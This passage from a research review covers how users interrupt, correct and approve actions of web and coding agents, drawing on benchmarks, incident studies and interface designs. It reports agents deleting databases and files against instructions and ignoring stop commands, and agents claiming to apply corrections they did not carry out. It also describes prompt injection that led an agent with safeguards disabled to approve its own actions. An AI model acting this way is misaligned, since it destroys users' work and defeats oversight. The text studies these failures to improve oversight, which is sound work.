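Ten blind and low-vision people then tried Morae, Operator and TaxyAI, the simpler agent on which Morae is based.

| Average per person | Morae | Operator | TaxyAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 129 seconds | 87 seconds | 56 seconds |
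| Tasks completed | 5.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Choices that matched the user's preferences | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |

All ten participants preferred Morae and rated their control over choices at 6.7 out of 7. Besides its pauses, Morae had the advantage of giving audio feedback and working with participants' own screen readers, while Operator ran in a remote browser that they could inspect only through images. Sighted users, who can see the other products on the page, might gain less from the pauses.

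People also differed in how often they wanted the agent to stop. One participant was comfortable letting it continue alone but thought others might want more pauses, and asked for a setting to control how often it stops.

Users took 42 seconds longer per task with Morae than with Operator. The timing models would count this as a poor result, but they measure only the time needed to reach a correct result, and they assume that the user knew from the start what that result would be. Someone choosing between three equally cheap flavours, or between a central hotel in Lisbon and a quiet one, is still deciding what to ask for. Users spent much of the extra time making these decisions, which the agent would otherwise have made for them.

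## Does the agent act on the correction?

Users can't assume that an agent will follow a correction. In a 2026 test of web agents, the best of six models met the user's final request in just over half of the tasks. A correction may also arrive too late, or the agent may apply it to only part of the work.

### How a message reaches a running agent

An agent works in cycles. In each cycle, a language model reads the conversation so far and chooses an action, then a program carries out the action and adds the result to the conversation. The model reads new text only at the start of a cycle, so it doesn't see a message that arrives mid-cycle until the next one.

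*KISS Sorcar* (Sen, 2026) describes an open-source agent that adds the user's steering message to the conversation before the model's next step. As with the GPT-6 models, an action already under way still finishes.

Some systems can also refuse or postpone a message. *Nexus* (2026), which describes software for running agents across cloud servers and personal devices, distinguishes steering from queueing. A steering message changes the current turn if the agent's program accepts it at a safe point. A queued message waits until the turn finishes successfully. If the turn ends before the agent uses a steering message, the message does not join the queue, so the user may have to send it again. According to Sen, Codex also distinguishes the two. For the Lisbon traveller, the message "Use 14 to 18 May" could therefore reach the agent at its next step or only after it has paid the fare.

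In KISS Sorcar, a stop signal can cancel a command that is still running, which a steering message cannot do. But the model may be choosing its next action when the user steps in. TaskVM handles this by numbering the versions of a task. When the user pauses the agent and changes something, TaskVM raises the number and discards any action the model chose under the old one. As Yang and colleagues point out, this doesn't reverse actions already sent to an application.

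The servers that run the model also need to respond to a correction. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a coding agent to change its plan while the model is still reading the project's files. The server should stop working on the old plan and block any output from it, but keep the calculations it has already made for the files, because the new plan needs them too.

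A third approach is to pause, edit and resume. LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, can pause an agent before types of action the developer has selected. The user then approves, edits or rejects the action, and the agent continues.

### Correcting the Lisbon trip at step 17

Suppose the traveller notices the wrong dates at step 17, while the agent is sending the friend a message. The agent has already reserved a hotel for 4 to 8 May but has not yet paid for the flight. The table shows what would probably happen.

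| What the traveller does | The message to the friend | What the agent keeps | What it must redo | What may stay wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halts the agent and starts a new run | Goes out unless the stop arrives first | Nothing, unless the traveller describes the first run | The whole task | The old hotel reservation, now alongside a new one |
| Sends a steering message | Goes out with the wrong dates | The conversation and the open pages | The flight search, the hotel and the message | Any of these that the agent overlooks |
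| Pauses, edits the dates and resumes | Goes out if the pause takes effect only between steps | Steps that do not depend on the dates | Steps that do | Any step the software does not recognize as depending on the dates |
| Sends a queued message | Goes out with the wrong dates | Everything up to step 30 | The flight, the hotel and the message | The fare, which the agent paid at step 24 |

Restarting gives the model a fresh conversation but doesn't undo what the agent did on the hotel's website. A new run with no record of the first could reserve a second room without canceling the first. Steering keeps more of the work, but the model has to identify everything the new dates affect. Editing the dates directly makes the instruction precise, though the software still has to identify which earlier steps relied on the old ones.

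An agent can react promptly to a correction and still fail to follow it. *IHBench* (2026), a test of voice agents, gives the example of an insurance caller who interrupts to say that an address was for work, not home. The agent has to stop talking, recognize the remark as a correction, use the new address, avoid repeating what the caller has already heard and continue from the right step.

### A benchmark of users who change their minds

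Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested how well web agents handle such changes. Their benchmark, InterruptBench, uses 165 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a faulty first request and a later message that put it right, and the researchers reviewed the results. The messages were of three kinds:

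- **Addition:** The first request leaves out a detail, which the message supplies. The Lisbon traveller might ask for a hotel and later add that it needs a lift.
- **Revision:** The first request contains a mistake, such as a wrong date, which the message corrects.
- **Retraction:** The first request includes an unnecessary condition, which the message removes. The traveller might ask for a pool and then decide to do without one.

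To time the interruption, the researchers first let the agent finish the task using only the faulty request. They then replayed that run and inserted the message 60% of the way through (after the sixth action in a run of ten). The agent continued from there, with the website as its earlier actions had left it.

The six models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Mistral Large 3. All date from 2025, so agents built on newer models may do better. The table shows the share of tasks in which the agent met the user's final request. The figures in brackets are for runs in which the agent never received the message.

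| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

The agents used the messages. They almost never met the final request without a revision, but Opus met it in 89 of 165 tasks when it received one. Zou and colleagues did not report how often each model succeeded when it had the right request from the start, so some of Opus's 76 failures may have happened because the task was too hard, not because it failed to follow the correction.

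The retraction results need particular care, partly because many of the extra conditions evidently made no difference to the answer. The researchers wanted every message to be essential, yet Opus met the final request in 50 tasks without receiving the retraction. Each model also failed between five and ten tasks when it received the retraction but completed them when it did not. Some of these failures may be chance, because an agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time.

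Interruptions had little effect on the number of actions when the user added a detail. The average change ranged from one fewer action for Opus to 0.8 more for Sonnet. With revisions, Opus took 12.0 actions when interrupted and 16.3 without an interruption. With retractions, it took 12.1 and 20.2. The uninterrupted agents were pursuing a mistaken or overly strict request, and some probably kept searching for something that did not exist, so these differences don't show that interrupting an agent saves work.

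Additions made Haiku write 44% more text per task and Opus 8% more. The increase was usually largest when the agent failed both with and without the message.

Most of the successes came within about ten actions of the message. On tasks like these, an agent that has not put a correction into effect by then probably won't.

In a separate test, the researchers spread the missing information and corrections over three messages. Opus succeeded in 42% of tasks, while Sonnet and Haiku did about as well as they had with a single message. The comparison is rough because the first requests were different in this test, but it suggests that a series of corrections can be harder to follow than one.

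### Does an early correction work better?

Zou and colleagues also inserted the message at four points in the run. Opus did better when the message came later, while the other three models in the table did slightly worse.

| Model | 20% of the way through | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 56% | 55% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 44% | 41% | 42% |
| Qwen3 | 32% | 33% | 27% | 28% |
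| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | 30% | 28% | 24% |

This table leaves out Haiku and Mistral because their published results appear to contain copying errors. Haiku's last three rows match DeepSeek's exactly on all five websites, and Mistral's last row matches Qwen's. In addition, Haiku's figure for the 60% point is 28%, but it was 37% or 38% in the main test.

The researchers conclude that large models can build on their earlier work when a correction comes late, while smaller ones keep relying on outdated assumptions. The evidence for this is weak. Only Opus did better with later interruptions, completing 16 more of the 165 tasks with the latest interruptions than with the earliest. Sonnet completed eight fewer. Differences of this size could be partly due to chance.

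The result for Opus also doesn't mean that users can safely wait to correct an agent. The benchmark's messages added information without invalidating the agent's progress, and the score depended only on whether the agent reached the goal. The Lisbon agent might act on a correction at step 25 and book the right flight, but the traveller would already have paid for the wrong one.

### New instruction, old dates

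One example from the benchmark shows how an agent can accept a correction without carrying it out. An agent was comparing walking and driving times from central Pittsburgh to Carnegie Mellon University when the user asked it to start from a place called Randyland instead. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, the agent changed the field and had the map recalculate the route before answering.

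The Lisbon agent could make the same mistake. It might reply that it has changed the dates to 14–18 May while the hotel form still contains 4–8 May. The traveller would have to check the form to notice the error.

Somewhat newer models also had trouble with changes partway through a task. *DeskCraft* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on desktop software tasks such as video editing and 3D design, with a language model playing the user. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 did best when the user asked for a specific correction, and worse when the user's interruption required a new plan. The researchers suggest that agents are better at small edits than at repairing a plan while keeping track of what they have already done.

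However, the different kinds of interaction involved different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect task difficulty. Even on a separate set of tasks with no user involvement, GPT-5.4 completed only 32%, compared with 28% of the interactive tasks.

### Stopping is not undoing

An agent that stops immediately still leaves its earlier actions in place. To roll them back, TaskVM has to act in the live applications again. It performs the opposite of each reversible action and takes a further step to make up for each compensatable one. Irreversible actions, such as paying the Lisbon fare, stay locked.

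Yang and colleagues used their automated benchmark to test whether agents restored an earlier state when a trial called for it. Every agent used the same model, GPT-5.6-sol. TaskVM restored the earlier state in 4 of 6 such trials. One comparison agent restored it in none of 3 trials, and the other in none of 5.

The comparison agents had no rollback function, so the result shows that having one helps, but not that TaskVM's design is better than others. Six trials are also too few to estimate the success rate reliably. Still, TaskVM failed twice even in simulated applications and with a function built for rollback, so users of live websites shouldn't expect rollback to work every time.

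TaskVM passed the benchmark's check on pausing and stopping in all 36 tasks, but it took about nine minutes per task, compared with about four for the simpler of the two comparison agents. The benchmark can't separate the time TaskVM spent on recovery from the time it spent on its other checks.

Rollback is easier when the agent works on a separate copy. KISS Sorcar gives each coding task its own branch, a separate version of the project that the user can merge or discard as a whole. Like PISTA's branches for spreadsheets, this protects the files but can't undo actions outside them, such as sending an email.

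Whether an action is reversible can also depend on how the agent performs it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear one project's cache. The agent deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. In another case, an agent exploring a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore their place.

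### When the agent continues anyway

These cases come from 695 incidents that the researchers drew from two public databases and sorted into 12 types of failure. Four of the types concern a user's ability to intervene. One incident can belong to several types.

| Failure | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The user cannot easily pause, redirect or limit the system | 81 | Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite an instruction to change nothing |
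| The user can see the problem but has no time to stop it | 60 | A coding agent in Cursor deleted a company's database and backups in about nine seconds |
| The user tries to stop the system or hand over to a person, without regaining control | 42 | An OpenClaw agent continued deleting emails after repeated stop commands |
| Nobody can properly undo or repair the result | 42 | The Antigravity deletion |

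The databases contain only incidents that became public, so the counts don't show how often agents fail. The counts also cover chatbots and voice assistants. Of the 42 incidents in which an attempt to regain control failed, 17 involved systems working largely on their own.

In the OpenClaw case, the user watched the agent delete messages from her inbox. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she said. By the time she got to her computer and ended the program, the agent had deleted more than 200 emails. Ending the program works even if the model fails to read or obey a stop command sent as a message.

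In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Ting Yan (2026) looked more closely at 30 incidents that users of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI had reported on GitHub, a site where developers share code. In 22 of them, the user tried to intervene and the outcome is known. The intervention fully contained the problem in six, partly contained it in eight and failed in eight.

Some of these agents stopped one activity and began another. A Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" when the agent started making unrequested edits. The agent stopped editing, then ran a command to reverse its changes without checking whether this would destroy unsaved work. A Codex user stopped a stalled attempt to shorten the conversation history, but the next message started the process again.

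Other cases left users unsure what had happened. In one Codex case, part of the system reported an error although another part had completed the change, and trying again created duplicate work. Another Codex user, after two restarts, saw an old checkpoint with a "Continue" button, but the record of later work had disappeared. The user did not press the button, fearing it might repeat actions that had already taken effect. Yan observes that both users were asking which version of their work was real, not how to undo a mistake.

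In 16 of the 30 incidents, the user noticed the problem only after it had caused damage. No user noticed it before the action began, but that is almost inevitable given how Yan chose the cases. Each had to involve an action, or a change in the agent's controls, with real consequences, so cases where the user prevented the action would rarely be included. Yan also favoured well-documented incidents and coded them alone, so the study is better evidence of how stopping an agent can fail than of how often it does.

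### What a failed correction does to the user

None of these studies measured whether people become slower or less willing to intervene after an agent ignores them, so the effects on effort and willingness described here are inferences.

When a correction fails, the user has to write another one, in addition to checking whether the first one worked. For example, if writing a correction takes 30 seconds and checking it takes 60, each attempt takes 90 seconds. The user would then spend an average of 100 seconds (90 ÷ 0.9) if each attempt had a 90% chance of working, and 180 seconds (90 ÷ 0.5) if the chance were 50%. These averages assume that the user always notices a failure and that later attempts are as likely to work as the first.

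A half-applied correction may be harder to deal with than one the agent ignores. If the Lisbon agent ignores the new dates, the traveller can see the mistake in the flight search. If it changes the flight but not the hotel, a traveller who checks only the flight will miss the mistake. The traveller would have to check each booking and message that the dates affect, which uses up some of the time that delegating was supposed to save.

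Repeated failures could also change how people intervene. Some may give up on corrections and start again, as one developer did with agents that didn't get "back on track". Others may step in earlier, or end the program instead of sending a message. The incident reports give limited evidence that users lose trust in instructions. In those that describe what users did next, users mostly turned to something they could inspect, such as an automatic check before every change to a file. Most of the reports end there, so it is unclear how long the new habits lasted.

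Such changes would also affect the usage records. An agent that often ignores corrections could have a low interruption rate because its users no longer think interrupting it is worth the trouble.

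## How should an agent be designed so that people can oversee it?

An agent should show its user what an action would change, keep the parts of its work that were right when the user corrects it, and ask before doing anything that has serious consequences and can't be undone. The evidence for these choices varies in strength, and no study has tested them all together. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of how to word a request for approval. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, they varied what 80 people saw before allowing or refusing an agent's actions.

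| Design choice | On the Lisbon trip | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show changes in units people reason about | "Flight: 4 to 8 May. You asked for 14 to 18 May" | People in the study by Hossain and colleagues approved fewer harmful actions when they saw more of the context | Moderate |
| Make corrections local | Change the dates without repeating the request | PISTA's users wrote shorter prompts but met about as many requirements | Moderate for typing, weak for results |
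| Keep finished work after a stop | A list of restaurants survives a change of flight | Users ask for it, but no study has isolated its effect | Weak |
| Offer starting points for wording a correction | "Cheaper", "more central" or "quieter" | PISTA's suggestions helped less when people were unsure of their goals | Weak |
| Reserve questions for consequential choices | Ask about the fare, not about every click | Morae's users got more of the choices they preferred, and testers missed most dangerous commands among routine prompts | Moderate |
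| Confirm that a correction took effect | Show the dates that each booking now contains | Agents sometimes accept a correction without carrying it out, but nobody has tested whether confirmation helps users | Strong for the problem, weak for the remedy |

### Show what an action would change

In one scenario that Hossain and colleagues describe, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor "summary totals only". Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look fine, so the user can spot the problem only by knowing what went into the file.

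Each participant made 12 decisions with one of four approval prompts. Half of the proposed actions broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time | NASA-TLX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds | 27 |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds | 32 |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds | 44 |
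| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds | 43 |

The fourth prompt quoted the user's instructions and showed, in the same place, that the agent was about to send the auditor an attachment drawn from raw invoice rows. The user had to judge whether this was allowed.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Organizing them around the consequence may have reduced harmful approvals further, by 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. With an uncertainty of about 12 points either way, chance is unlikely to explain the whole 22.5-point gap between the first and third prompts.

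The organized prompt did not help when the harm depended on a chain of steps. People approved 7 of 30 such actions with the organized prompt, the same number as with the log. One sentence may be too short for these cases, and Hossain and colleagues suggest showing the chain step by step.

The fuller prompts also took about twice as long to answer as the short description and raised workload by about 16 points. Showing one for every click would exhaust the user, so designers have good reason to keep them for important actions.

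### Keep the rest of the work

To keep the rest of the work when a user edits one step, the software has to track which other steps depend on it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) similarly recommends that an agent waiting for approval suspend only the actions that need the result, continue with the others, and check the suspended actions against current data before carrying them out. An agent planning a trip to Lisbon could then look for restaurants while the traveller reconsiders the flight.

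Returning to a saved version can also destroy good work, even when the rollback works perfectly. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) used small tests on local files to simulate a colleague editing a file after an agent had changed it. Restoring the original file removed both the agent's change and the colleague's work. A merge could remove only the agent's change when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but it did not go ahead when they overlapped. A rollback button should therefore first check whether anyone has edited the file since the agent changed it.

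After a correction, the agent should display the new values from the live page, because its own report may be wrong. If the traveller saw "Flight: 14 to 18 May" beside "Hotel: 4 to 8 May", they would know that the agent had made only half of the correction. A green tick should not replace these values, because ticks based on an agent's own account may have made people overconfident in an earlier experiment.

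### Magentic-UI: planning and working together

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source research prototype that combines several of these choices. A lead agent, the Orchestrator, directs other agents that browse the web, write code and handle files. It treats the user as another member of the team and can assign them a step.

The user and the agent first agree on a plan. If the request is unclear, the Orchestrator asks a question. It then lists the steps in ordinary language, and the user can edit them or ask for changes in a message. Work begins only when the user accepts the plan. The plans are short, with a median of two steps on three of the four benchmarks, so one step can cover many clicks. The agent may also do more within a step than the step's description suggests.

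During the run, the user sees a live browser beside the agent's messages. They can pause the agent, type a clarification, or take control immediately by clicking in the browser. After taking control, they tell the agent what they changed and let it continue. The agent asks for help only if it needs clarification or its attempts have failed. If the plan stops working, the agent proposes a new one for the user to approve.

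Guards require the user's approval for risky actions. Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval, while scrolling never does. Clicking a button may be irreversible, so a language model checks whether each click needs approval.

Requiring approval for an agent's actions protects the user only if the agent can't give that approval itself. The researchers tried 24 attacks, including fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions. None succeeded with the normal safeguards on. When the researchers disabled the safeguards, hidden instructions led the agent to log into its own interface and approve its own actions.

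### What Magentic-UI's participants liked and disliked

Twelve people used Magentic-UI for an hour and ran three tasks at once. They rated its usability at 74.6 out of 100. Nine found it easy to use, but only five said they would like to use it frequently.

Seven participants edited plans to add their own preferences, and many liked being able to take over when the agent made a mistake or when they wanted to make a choice themselves. They welcomed approval checks on payments, emails and subscriptions. But six saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, and three disliked having to approve a new plan straight after asking for it. Four wanted a third option besides approving or rejecting an action, and four wanted to change a completed step and continue from there.

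The most common complaint, from eight people, was that the system was slow. Some also found its explanations and plans too wordy. Three said it didn't account for their changes to the plan. One of them said it "had a set idea of what it wanted to do".

The comments help identify problems, but the study had no comparison version, so it can't show that planning together or sharing the browser improved oversight. The sessions were probably the same as those in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first experiment, because the two papers share authors, the number of participants and a task about aquarium passes. If so, people found the system easy to use even though about half of their attempts ended with a wrong result. One participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" after noticing that the agent was taking ticket prices from an unofficial website.

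### What stopped new users from staying in control?

Magentic-UI's participants already knew something about agents. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026) studied 31 people who had never used one, though most used chatbots often. The researchers first reviewed 102 products marketed as agents and sorted their advertised uses into operating other software, creating things such as slides, and giving advice. They then watched people use OpenAI's Operator or a rival agent, Manus, for one task of each sort: planning a holiday, making slides, or deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal development.

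Participants generally completed the tasks, which the researchers had chosen to be easy. They still met five barriers.

| Barrier | Example | Advice from Shome and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The agent behaves in ways users don't expect | Asked to take over the browser and sign in, one person thought the agent wanted them to make the slides | Let users edit the plan, pause, stop and roll back |
| It assumes that users trust it | It chose a hotel room without asking about beds or views | Ask at the start about preferences and how much the agent may do alone |
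| It doesn't fit how they work | Removing some text from one slide seemed to take longer than creating the other seven | Support comments, small edits and selective undo on the product itself |
| It creates too much to read and write | Important events were buried in long logs, and rules for choosing flights were hard to put into words | Highlight milestones, and let users choose from examples or demonstrate what they want |
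| It doesn't recognize its own limits | Operator froze without an error message, so some users blamed themselves | Detect repeated failures, and distinguish finished, blocked and uncertain work |

Several participants wanted a stop or pause button. Manus displayed an invitation to send new messages while it was working, but some participants missed it and others feared that a message would derail the agent. A control therefore needs a visible label and a plain explanation of what it does, such as "The agent will read this after its current step and keep its work."

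The researchers observed the barriers directly, but the advice is their interpretation, and they did not build a version that followed it. Fourteen of the 31 participants also ran into operational errors, such as websites blocking the agent. Current products may freeze less often.

### Two lists of options for designers

The taxonomy by Liang and colleagues groups 21 design considerations into four categories: seven about how users make requests, six about how the agent explains its activity, four about user control, and four about what users expect the agent to do. The list is a reminder that a stop button is of little use to someone who has left the room, unless the agent also notifies them. The taxonomy doesn't rank the options or show which ones help people catch errors.

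Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, look beyond the screen. They argue that long use of automation weakens the attention and expertise that oversight requires. If developers also train agents on users' approvals, tired users may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. This feedback loop is a hypothesis, but the paper draws on decades of research into automation. Its inventory of remedies has six categories:

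- **Strategic friction:** Make people think before they approve, for instance by recording their own answer before they see the agent's.
- **Decision design:** Limit what the agent may do alone, and group related changes so that people can review them together.
- **Behavioural monitoring:** Watch for signs of inattention, such as reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same.
- **Training and exercises:** Have people practise the task without AI and learn what errors to expect.
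- **Workload and scheduling:** Use breaks, rotations and shifts to limit fatigue.
- **Role design:** Choose competent overseers, and don't reward them for approving quickly.

The last three categories mostly concern employers. A traveller can't work in shifts, but the agent could ask them to enter their dates before showing any flights, then compare those dates with the booking. Some remedies also have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike added friction and that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.

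### A design for the Lisbon trip

Chen and colleagues recommend matching oversight to the impact of an action. For low-risk navigation, a log and a later check may be enough, while high-impact actions generally need a preview or approval. A simple calculation can help with the cases in between. An agent should ask when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, d is the chance that the user would notice if asked, L is the loss that the user would then avoid, and c is the cost of the user's time.

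Suppose two friends are joining the Lisbon trip and will buy their own tickets when they receive the dates. The airline will hold a seat for 24 hours at no charge, after which the traveller has to pay a non-refundable fare of €200. There is a 3% chance that the dates are wrong and, if they are, a 60% chance that the traveller would notice. A decision takes 33 seconds of the traveller's time, worth 18 cents at €20 an hour.

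Asking before the payment saves an average of €3.60 (0.03 × 0.6 × €200), far more than it costs. If holding the wrong seat costs only €5 in wasted time, asking saves 9 cents on average and isn't worthwhile. A wrong email could be the most expensive mistake, because both friends might buy €200 tickets. Asking before sending it would save an average of €7.20.

| Action | Can the traveller undo it? | Cost of a mistake | Could the traveller spot it? | Oversight |
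|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | Yes | A few minutes | Yes, if the dates are visible | No question; show the dates beside the results and let the traveller edit them |
| Holding a seat | Mostly, though a better fare may disappear | Small | The dates, yes; a better flight elsewhere, probably not | No question; send a notice with the dates, the deadline and a release button |
| Paying | No | €200 | Yes, with the right facts in the prompt | Block the payment if the dates differ from the request, then ask for approval |
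| Emailing the friends | No, only send a correction | Up to €400 | Yes, the message is short | Wait until the booking is confirmed, then show the recipients and the text for approval |

The 24-hour hold gives the traveller time to review an irreversible payment without losing the seat. In the original story, the agent emailed the friend before paying for the flight. If the agent pays first, the email can quote the confirmed booking, so this step becomes safer without an extra question.

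If the traveller stops the agent, the screen should list what remains in place: "Seat held until 6 p.m. tomorrow. Nothing paid. No email sent." If they change the dates, the agent should keep the restaurant list, release the old seat, search again and show the dates of the new hold.

Waghmare and Sufi have a stricter test of whether an action can be undone. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. An email to outsiders fails the test even if the sender can delete it. A refund may also fail, because it returns the money but may not reverse other consequences.

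These labels still require judgement. One of the two authors reviewed 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and the resulting ratings matched the project's draft labels for only 75. If the designer is unsure whether an action is reversible, the agent should ask.

The calculation uses illustrative numbers and ignores how each extra question may make the user less careful with the next one. If the traveller couldn't tell a good travel insurance policy from a bad one, d would be close to zero and asking would be pointless. The agent would need to explain the difference or get an independent check.

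### Does taking part defeat the purpose of delegating?

A participant in the Magentic-UI study said that watching the agent the whole time "defeats the whole purpose". This is a sound objection, because if the traveller has to watch the agent take 30 steps, they might as well book the trip themselves.

The Lisbon design requires two approvals. At 33 seconds each, they take about a minute, so the traveller still saves a lot of time if booking by hand would take ten minutes. The remaining work is mainly decisions the traveller may want to make anyway, such as whether a cheaper flight is worth an early start. Many of Magentic-UI's participants wanted to run tasks in the background, and some felt more comfortable doing so because the system had guards.

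Occasional help can also make an agent more successful. Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on 162 difficult questions, with a language model playing the user. The agent answered 30% correctly on its own and 52% with help from a simulated user who had notes on how to solve each task. It asked for help in only 10% of tasks. But the simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. Real users rarely have such notes, so the gain with them would probably be smaller.

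The objection is strongest when mistakes do little harm or when checking the work takes as long as doing it. A user who wants a rough list of restaurants should be able to turn off all of the agent's questions and just read the result.

### Should automated checks replace the user?

Automated checks have been better than people at spotting dangerous commands, as in the experiment with paid testers. Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that compares each action with the user's instructions and the history of the files involved. They tested it on 240 runs in which two small language models, acting as agents, faced an attack. The agents carried out a harmful action in 110 runs without the monitor and in 13 when it could block actions. The monitor also stopped some legitimate work, so the agents completed 206 of 240 harmless runs instead of 214.

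The objection is right about facts that a program can compare. If the traveller asked for 14 to 18 May and the form contains 4 to 8 May, software should catch the difference without relying on a tired person.

But the check depends on information about what the user wants. When Hossain and colleagues removed the comparison with the user's instructions, the monitor caught only 30 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69. It also raised three times as many false alarms. If the traveller has never mentioned a dislike of early flights, the monitor has no such preference to compare with the agent's actions.

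A program can detect that an action goes beyond the user's request, but only the user can decide to extend the request. In Yan's experiment with the simulated day, the automated reviewer sent all seven actions that went beyond the assigned task to the participants, who approved them 46% of the time. For example, 37 of 44 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked for this. Some may have been careless, but others may have thought the call was a good idea.

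The two kinds of check therefore work best together. The software should block clear violations and send the user the cases that depend on preference or missing evidence, with a note on what it could not verify. Someone still has to test the software, because users may trust a summary that sounds confident but is wrong.

### How to test a design

A good test would plant errors in an agent's work and measure whether people notice them, whether their corrections succeed, and how much effort this takes. If people notice 60% of errors with one design and successfully correct 70% of those, they fix 42% of all errors. With another design, they might notice only 50% but correct 90% of those, and so fix 45%. A study that measured only detection would rate the first design higher, even though people fix fewer errors with it.

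The test could use a live agent on working copies of travel websites and compare four versions of its interface. Two would show the trip's facts beside the request, and two would show an ordinary log of actions. Within each pair, one version would allow local edits and the other only chat messages. The agent, its questions and its speed would stay the same, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each feature separately.

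Each participant would supervise six trips with one version. Four trips would go well. In one of the other two, the agent would enter the wrong dates before holding a seat. In the other, the experimenter would announce new dates partway through, and the agent would accept the correction but change only the flight. People become more suspicious after discovering an error, so the researchers would vary the order of the trips, hide the results until the end, and keep most trips free of errors. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, half of the proposed actions were harmful, far more than most users would encounter.

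For each planted error, the researchers would record:

- whether the participant noticed it before the payment or email;
- whether every booking and message was right at the end;
- how long the correction took and how many words it needed;
- how confident the participant was that the result was right.

The researchers would also count how often people stopped the agent when it was working correctly, since a design that led people to reject everything would catch every error. After each trip, participants would rate their sense of control and complete NASA-TLX. The researchers would report mental demand and frustration separately, and decide in advance how much extra load they would accept for a given number of corrected errors. Shome and colleagues suggest further measures, such as how often an agent gets stuck and whether people use rollback.

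The test would need more people than most studies of agents have had. To detect an improvement from 40% to 60% in the share of people who fix a given error, with 80% power, the standard formula gives

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.2² ≈ 94

for each side of the comparison. Half of all participants would have each feature, so about 190 people could test both, provided that neither feature changes the effect of the other much. Finding out whether the features work better together would take a larger study.

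Planted errors could also test how well people oversee agents in everyday work, where they are less alert than in a laboratory. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors canaries and suggest that an employer could give a worker who misses one a break, a different task or more training. The software would have to block the planted action even if the user approved it. Employers could misuse the results to judge individual workers, and people might learn to recognize the planted errors while still missing real ones.
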